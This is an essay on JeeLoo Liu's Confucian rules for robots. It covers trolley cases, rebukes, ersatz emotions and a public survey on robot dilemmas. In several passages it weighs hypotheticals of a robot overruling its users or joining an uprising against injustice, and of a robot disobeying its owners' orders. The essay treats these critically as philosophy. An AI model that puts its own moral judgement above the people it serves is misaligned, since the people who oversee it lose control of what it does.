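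What CR1 requires of the car depends on how its job is described. Liu describes its duty as safe driving for its driver, but a manufacturer could equally define it as driving safely for everyone on the road, which would give the car a reason to swerve. CR1 provides no way to choose between these descriptions. Liu's version also produces the self-protective car of the 2016 study, which people wanted for themselves but would have preferred others not to use, favoring utilitarian cars for them instead.

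CR2 also goes back to the 2006 book. Confucius said not to impose on others what one would not wish for oneself. Liu prefers this to the Christian Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. People agree more about what they don't want, such as humiliation, theft or injury, than about what they want, so the negative version carries less risk of forcing one's own tastes on someone else.

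But a robot has no wishes to consult, so Liu proposes programming it with a scale of human preferences, modelled on the "preference function" in Hilary Putnam's 1967 paper on functionalism. Putnam imagined a machine that ranks possible outcomes, learns from experience and has "pain sensors" to detect damage to its body. It ranks signals from these sensors very low, so it tries to avoid whatever causes them. Liu adds that the machine should give a negative value to harm to humans.

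This addition is harder to design than the original. Putnam's machine needs to rank only what happens to itself, and its sensors detect the damage, but Liu's robot has to rank what happens to other people. People disagree about what is worst, so somebody must decide whose ranking to program. The addition also changes reciprocity, because the robot only looks up a value, while someone who follows Confucius's saying imagines being in the other person's place. Liu used to translate *shu* as "empathy", presumably because it involves this kind of imagining.

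CR3 is not a flat ban on lying, because Liu thinks that a virtuous person may sometimes lie. The robot would learn from examples of trustworthy people, though she admits that collecting enough examples would be daunting. CR4 rests on a saying that the superior person is not for or against anything absolutely but does what is right. It gives the robot flexibility but no standard of what is appropriate, so that standard too would have to come from the databank. Liu wants CR5 and CR6 to rule out robots that swear or are insolent, dismissive or defiant.

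For Confucius, humaneness includes helping others to establish themselves and bringing out what is good in them. Liu restricts this in CR7, so that the robot helps only when a person asks and does not decide for itself what would be good for that person.

Liu leaves out filial piety, although the family is at the centre of Confucian ethics. In her view, filial piety is a one-way devotion that children owe their parents, and it arises from the natural human family, to which robots do not belong. Loyalty, humility, respectfulness and propriety already cover the behaviour it would require of robots. An exclusive bond between a robot and its designer or adopted parent could also endanger society. Leaving out filial piety is a sensible precaution, but it does not remove this danger entirely, because whoever assigns a robot's role under CR1 could define the role as serving one person.

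### What the robot does at the lever

If the robot is the driver of the trolley or a railway worker, Liu says its duty under CR1 is to cause the least harm possible, so it pulls the lever and one person dies instead of five. If the robot is only passing by, CR1 gives it no duty to act and CR2 makes it prefer inaction, so it leaves the lever alone and five people die. In the footbridge case, the robot does not push the man, whatever its role.

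Liu accepts that her robot departs from ordinary moral judgement in the passer-by case, where most people would pull the lever. She argues that when both acting and not acting would harm people, we would want self-regulating machines to choose not to act. Her view has some merit, since a robot may misjudge a situation, and few people would want every passing machine to be ready to kill one person whenever it calculates that this will save more. But it also means that the robot lets four more people die even when its calculation is right.

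The footbridge verdict is harder to derive from the rules. In Liu's description, the robot on the bridge is a safety inspector. If a railway worker's role is to minimise harm, and CR1 comes before everything else, an inspector would seem to have a duty to push. Liu says only that pushing would clearly violate Confucian rules. She could reply that no role includes pushing someone off a bridge, but that would put moral limits on roles that CR1 does not state.

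*中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (侯 2022), a Japanese-language survey of AI ethics in China, summarises two replies to the three-rule version. Wu Tongli (吴童立) argued that trolley cases leave out too much of real moral situations, and that Liu oversimplifies loyalty, reciprocity and humaneness by turning them into rules. In Confucian thought, all three depend on a person's changing relations with a community. Fang Xudong (方旭东) objected that a robot that puts its role first may become morally indifferent, and doubted that it would help the child about to fall into a well in Mencius's example.

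The four added rules partly address Wu's objection, since CR4 requires attention to the situation, but they do less to address Fang's. CR1 gives a robot gardener that passes the well no duty to the child, CR2 only prohibits actions, and CR7 concerns moral improvement at someone's request. Liu's preference for inaction does not apply, because a rescue would harm nobody. Only CR4 could require the robot to attempt one, but Liu never says whether it does, and she does not use CR4 in the trolley cases. Asimov's First Law, despite its faults, clearly requires the rescue.

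Two of Liu's claims about CR2 are hard to reconcile. She considers it more flexible than Asimov's law because the robot can weigh harm against other things that people dislike. If people dislike radical injustice more than physical injury, she says, robots with a suitable role could conceivably join an uprising against it. Yet at the end of the chapter she says that CR2 protects people from robots that would deliberately sacrifice someone for a greater good. A robot that is allowed to hurt people to end an injustice is weighing harms against benefits, which is what Liu found dangerous in the utilitarian robot.

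She might remove the conflict by ruling out some harms regardless of the benefits, but the chapter contains no algorithm showing how the ranking works. Liu says that her critique is largely conceptual and does not cover technical implementation. That is reasonable for a philosopher comparing theories, but her case for CR2 over its rivals depends on a "carefully calculated preference ordering", and nobody can check what that ordering would permit until someone calculates it.

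### "Not a vessel"

A more general objection to Confucian machines comes from the *Analects* itself. In passage 2.12, Confucius says that the noble person (*junzi*) is not a vessel, meaning a tool with a limited use. *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* (Seok 2024) explains why this leads many Confucian scholars to regard "Confucian AI" as a contradiction in terms. People cultivate Confucian virtue by living in particular relationships, not by following programmed rules, and a computer running a program seems to be exactly the kind of vessel Confucius had in mind. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro 2026), an introduction to Chinese perspectives on AI ethics, takes its title from the passage.

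Seok thinks designers could meet the objection by training a system to recognise the duties of its role and develop dispositions suited to the people it deals with, instead of programming it with a complete set of rules. On this view, a companion robot would learn over time how to be a companion to a particular person.

Liu's hybrid design leaves room for such learning, but CR1 works against it. She wants robots to be specialised and says it would be a mistake to build a "universal robot" like those in the play *R.U.R.* A machine with one job is a vessel, and Liu has good safety reasons for wanting it to be one. The objection therefore counts against her use of the noble person as a model for robots, but not against her rules as a way to make robots safe and useful.

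### Should a robot scold its user?

Researchers at the Colorado School of Mines were among the first to use Liu's rules. In *Confucian Robot Ethics*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) quote her original three rules and use the one on humaneness, now CR7, to argue that a robot may blame a person it works with. In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) argue that a robot must be willing to do this even when it is impolite.

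They begin with their group's own experiments, in which participants read about or watched a person telling a robot to destroy the computer in a room with two computers. The robot asked only which one the person meant. Afterwards, participants were more inclined to think that destroying the computer was permissible. A robot that politely asks for clarification can thus weaken people's moral norms without anyone intending it.

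Zhu and colleagues consider Confucian friendship a better model. Good friends remonstrate with each other, and it is wrong to please a friend who is about to do something bad. They add that a rebuke works best before the act, when the robot first detects a bad intention in a request. The person may then feel shame, which Mencius considered the beginning of righteousness, and may eventually learn to do without the robot's criticism.

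Their article came out before CR5 and CR6 were in print, but it is hard to reconcile with them. A robot that must always be humble and respectful can refuse to destroy a computer, as CR7 requires, but it can hardly scold its user. A compromise could draw on Liu's own discussion of loyalty, where she notes that for Confucius a loyal minister offers the ruler counsel and does not obey blindly. A robot could likewise tell its user, firmly and courteously, that the request is wrong. This would avoid the silent approval in the experiments, though it might not cause the shame that Zhu and colleagues hope for.

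It is also uncertain whether shame would help. Elder, in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, compares the proposal with research on teaching. Students who thought a machine had commented on their drafts rewrote much more than students who received a teacher's criticism, which they tended to take personally. Language learners with a robot tutor made more mistakes early on but improved significantly in the longer term, perhaps because they were less afraid of embarrassment. These studies suggest that people learn some things better from a robot because it does not seem to judge them. A robot might lose this advantage if it began to rebuke them. However, the studies are not about moral learning, and Elder thinks shame can still contribute to moral development.

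### Better than people

At the end of the chapter, Liu explains why she prefers Confucian ethics to other forms of virtue ethics, which would recommend many of the same traits. Confucians aim to cultivate "superior" people who stand above the masses, which she openly calls moral elitism. Nobody can manufacture superior human beings, but she argues that since designers may have a great deal of control over robots, they should make them morally better than people and not copy human failings.

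Liu also gives human self-preservation as a reason. She expects the most advanced robots to far surpass human beings in intellect, and she warns that if they are not morally superior as well, they might one day threaten human wellbeing "or even survival".

Even so, most of the protection in her scheme comes from restrictions. The robot keeps to its role, waits for a request before it helps anyone, and prefers inaction when every option is harmful. Without these limits, a morally superior robot would not necessarily be safer. A robot that judged injustice better than its users could have stronger grounds for overruling them, and if CR2 permits it to join an uprising, the outcome would depend heavily on whether its judgement really was better.

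## Artificial emotions and a public survey on robot dilemmas

While Liu was working on rules for robots, she was also developing a design in which something like emotion guides the machine. Seok lists a 2020 essay that Liu wrote for a Taiwanese AI network on why designers of moral robots must consider emotions. In 2021, she made this argument to engineers in a paper for the International Conference on Social Robotics.

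### Reading emotions and having them

Rosalind Picard of MIT named the field of affective computing with a 1997 book. Researchers in the field build machines that detect what a user feels, for instance from the face or voice, and respond suitably. Liu thinks this kind of emotional intelligence is not enough. Con artists illustrate the problem, since they also read other people's feelings well. In the 2021 paper, she argues that social robots can become artificial moral agents only if they also have "ersatz emotions", meaning internal states that serve some of the functions emotions serve in people.

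Some of Liu's evidence concerns whether people would accept an emotional robot, which is a separate question from whether a robot needs emotions to act well. Students were eager to talk to Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chat program, and some at Georgia Tech asked their AI teaching assistant, Jill Watson, for a date. After Sony stopped maintaining its robot dog AIBO, a Japanese company held a Buddhist farewell ceremony for the dogs. Liu concludes that people willingly engage with systems they know are artificial. She also cites experiments by Gray and Wegner (2012), who found that robots that seem to have emotions make people uneasy. She suggests that less humanlike designs or familiarity might solve this problem.

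Some machine ethicists think robots should not have emotions. According to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), ethical robots must recognise human feelings and deal with them properly but should have none themselves, because following a principle is better than being subject to emotional whims. This is a strong objection to the common argument that emotions are needed because moral judgement alone does not move people to act, since a robot's designer can connect its judgement directly to its motors.

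But emotions also make people notice what matters before they start to deliberate. Liu Xiaoli, a philosopher at Renmin University of China, argued at a forum described in the Berggruen Institute's *Is AI Mindless?* (2020) that an artificial moral agent needs an "emotional trigger", a sensitivity to moral situations that goes beyond perception. The robot gardener that passes a child about to fall into a well lacks this sensitivity. A working substitute for commiseration would make the child's danger a reason to stop, whatever the robot's job.

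### Emotions in a machine that feels nothing

JeeLoo Liu bases her proposal on Don Howard and Ioan Muntean's (2017) version of moral functionalism. Moral functionalists hold that ethical properties supervene on natural, descriptive ones, so two agents cannot differ morally without also differing in some way a scientist could describe. Howard and Muntean add an account of the moral agent that defines each moral decision by how it depends on the present input, the agent's previous output (a kind of "moral memory") and the agent's other moral states, past and present. The account leaves out what the agent is made of and whether it feels anything.

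Suppose a care robot is lifting a patient and she winces. The robot has a record that she cried out the last time it kept going, but it also gives weight to her wish to get out of bed. It stops, asks her what hurts and tries another grip, and from then on it lifts her more slowly. Signs of distress produce a state in the robot's program that leads it to help. On a functionalist view, that state plays the role of commiseration, even if the robot has no subjective experience.

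A functionalist about emotions would not need the word "ersatz", because if commiseration is whatever plays this role, the robot's commiseration is real. The word makes better sense if Liu is a functionalist only about moral agency and leaves open whether a human emotion is more than its causes and effects. She can then describe a robot's shame or compassion without claiming that the robot is conscious.

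There is also a practical difficulty in defining emotions functionally, which requires specifying both their causes and their effects. Rainer Reisenzein and colleagues, whose work on computer models of emotion Liu uses, point out that psychologists largely agree about the causes but less about the effects. They also cite a count of at least 150 theories of emotion in psychology and philosophy, so an engineer who wants to build "shame" must first choose an account of it.

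### Four sentiments instead of empathy

Empathy is the obvious candidate for a robot's moral emotion. Michael Slote, a leading moral sentimentalist, bases morality on it, and engineers have already tried to implement it. Liu describes a robot game companion that encourages a losing player, lets the player take back a poor move, suggests better moves and sometimes plays badly on purpose.

Liu considers empathy the wrong model, and her example suggests one reason. The companion's strategies are all meant to make the player feel better, but none requires the robot to judge whether that is the right thing to do. A robot guided only by its user's feelings would have trouble refusing a user who badly wanted something wrong. Empathy also provides little guidance on the robot's own conduct.

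Liu instead proposes that designers build Mencius's four moral sentiments into robots from the start, as a top-down structure. Commiseration would do much of what empathy does. The other three could restrain it, since a robot with a sense of right and wrong might pity its user and still refuse a request. The proposal also differs from the work of Cynthia Breazeal, who built the expressive robot Kismet at MIT. Liu says Breazeal's robots have self-centred emotions, which evaluate events around the robot and prompt behaviour that maintains its own "well-being".

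Liu supports her choice by distinguishing the four moral sentiments from the seven natural emotions, which include joy, anger and fear. Neo-Confucians in China and Korea debated this distinction for centuries. Zhu Xi, Wang Fuzhi and the Korean philosopher Yi Hwang held that the four sentiments are purely good, while the natural emotions are neither good nor bad in themselves but can drive good actions. A designer who can choose would naturally start with the four sentiments. Xunzi's low opinion of inborn feelings is another reason to be selective.

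But the four may not be possible without the seven. Liu says that anger could be the emotional basis of shame and disgust, and she notes that Wang Yangming reduced the sense of right and wrong to liking and disliking. If they are right, a robot needs something like anger to be disgusted by cruelty. Liu's view that emotions are harmful only in excess would allow this, but the designer would have to keep the robot's anger moderate, which is harder than leaving it out.

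### Does "ersatz" remove the contradiction?

In the chapter on the seven rules, Liu says that robots "cannot have our innate moral sentiments", yet two years earlier she proposed the same four sentiments as the basis of robot design. Taken literally, the two statements are compatible, because engineers can give robots substitutes for the feelings they can't be born with. The preference function behind CR2 is already close to such a substitute.

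The two designs could still lead to different behaviour. Liu discusses Joshua Greene's theory that people refuse to push the man off the footbridge because killing someone at close quarters arouses strong emotion. She says that her Confucian robot would decide without the unconscious emotional struggles people have in such cases. A robot with substitute emotions might well have similar struggles, since commiseration would move it to save both the five people on the track and the man beside it. Liu does not say in the chapter how the sentiments and the rules would work together, or which would prevail. One natural arrangement would be for the sentiments to alert the robot to a problem and the rules to limit its response.

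### Can a machine care?

Many Confucians would object that a substitute for compassion is not compassion. Confucius complained that people in his day called it filial piety to feed their parents, and he asked how this differed from feeding their dogs and horses if they lacked reverence. *Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?* (2025) applies a similar thought to health care, arguing that emotional AI can at best simulate emotional exchange because it lacks authentic emotions and a virtuous character and cannot resonate with another person. An earlier conference abstract, *Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?* (2023), gives impatience as an example of what is missing. A robot has no impatience to overcome, as a daughter does when she stays patient with her father at three in the morning.

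Other Chinese philosophers have made related points. Liu Xiaoli holds that a machine with moral emotions must really experience them. In *见与未见* (付 2026), or "Seen and Unseen", Fu Changzhen of East China Normal University bases Confucian ethics on an embodied empathy that arises when one sees another being. Fu also looks for a model of emotion that goes beyond computation and simulation.

A functionalist can answer part of this. In Confucius's own example, the difference usually shows in behavior. A reverent son listens, notices what his father has left on the plate and gives up his evening, while someone feeding a horse does not. A robot could learn to do at least the first two. *On the Possibility of Robots Having Emotions*, a thesis on Kismet and another MIT robot, Leonardo, goes further. It identifies the components shared by theories of emotion and concludes that both robots can have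 emotions even though they lack subjective feelings. A critic who thinks feeling is the essential component will reject that conclusion, but Liu needs only the weaker claim that a robot with such states behaves better than one without them.

Functionalism does not resolve two other worries. According to the 2025 article, care robots may weaken children's sense of responsibility for their ageing parents, which could happen even if the robots had real feelings. The other worry is deception, because Liu's evidence that people engage knowingly with machines does not cover a patient with dementia who believes that the robot loves her. In *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), participants who judged three scenarios accepted a robot's lie about the outside world told to spare someone pain, but not a lie about its own capabilities. A robot's claim to feel sorry for its user would come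 close to the second kind of lie, and CR3, the rule on trustworthiness, ought to prevent it.

### Sixty dilemmas

In March 2022 Liu launched an online survey to find out what people want from robots. Yu Bai, a computer engineer at Fullerton, was the other principal investigator. In *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*, a call for participants on a Chinese philosophy blog, Liu explained that she needed to know which virtue people rank higher when two conflict, such as loyalty and humaneness, or obedience and righteousness.

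The survey has four sets of 15 scenarios, and each set takes about ten minutes. The sets concern robot-assisted suicide, lying, whom a rescue robot should save first, and whether a robot should disobey orders that violate moral principles. Participants can answer in English, Spanish, or traditional or simplified Chinese. They give their age, sex, location and cultural background, and say whether they work in health care or disaster response.

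The project's website, California State University, Fullerton's *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Social Robots*, describes the answers as training data. In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people label examples and an algorithm learns from the labels. In this project, people label dilemmas with moral judgements. A well-known precedent is the Moral Machine experiment (2018), an online game in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare.

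One scenario in the California State University, Fullerton questionnaire concerns a 94-year-old woman who lives alone with a care robot. She is frail but otherwise healthy and mentally sharp. Several human carers have quit because of her vicious temper and verbal abuse. Her children, who can't stand living with her, bought the robot and told it to report emergencies to them. One night she falls in the bathroom, hits her head and lies unconscious but breathing. The robot notifies the children, who tell it to leave her alone and let nature take its course. Should it disobey and try to revive her or call for help?

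The scenario is in the set on assisted suicide, although the woman never asked to die. It tests loyalty well because the robot's role is to look after her, but her children own it. CR1 seems to require the robot to call an ambulance, provided that its role is to care for her and not to obey whoever paid for it. The details about her temper should make no difference. If they change people's answers, a robot trained on those answers could learn to make less effort for unpleasant patients.

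Liu presented a "partial result" of the survey in *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Care Robots and Confucian Virtue Ethics* (Liu 2022), a paper for a conference in Florence that December. The public abstract gives neither the number of participants nor any findings. The sample would be hard to generalise from, since Liu recruited through a philosophy blog and asked readers to pass the survey on to students, friends and family. Some of the wording is also loaded, as in a scenario about whether a robot should help a depressed woman end "her miserable existence".

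### Should robots learn from ordinary people?

According to the website, the data will help train robots to "act and think like humans do". But Liu also wants robots to be morally better than people, and it is difficult to see how a survey open to anyone could produce such robots. Her databank was supposed to record what virtuous people do, and the survey has no way to identify which respondents are virtuous.

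Liu has a partial defence, because she asks people what a robot should do, and people often judge better than they behave. Someone who would be tempted to ignore a cruel old woman on the bathroom floor may still say that the robot should call for help. A robot trained on such answers could act better than most of the people who gave them, but it would still share their errors of judgement.

Liu could also give the survey a smaller role. The 2022 abstract presents Confucian virtue ethics as a response to what people expect of care robots, which suggests that the tradition supplies the virtues and the public helps to rank them. But ranking the virtues is most of the moral decision in a dilemma. In one scenario, a 72-year-old woman with terminal cancer asks her robot to help her die. Liu's chapter rules out such help under her first rule, CR1, while participants read in the consent form that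 no answer is the "right" one. If a large majority said the robot should help, Liu would have to reject either their answer or CR1.

Averaging the answers would not settle the matter either. The survey collects demographic information to record regional and cultural differences, so a designer would have to choose between one robot for everybody and different robots for different publics. Liu Xiaoli warned in 2020 that conflicts between ethical codes would paralyse a machine with every human code built in. A moral realist like JeeLoo Liu could most safely use the data as a check on her rules. Where the public strongly disagrees with them, she would need to revise the rules or explain why they are right.

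That argument would have fit naturally in the book. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *2019 Andrew Carnegie Fellows Recipient* still lists the project, but no book from it appears to have come out by December 2026. Liu's latest known publication on robots is the 2023 chapter, which does not mention the survey.
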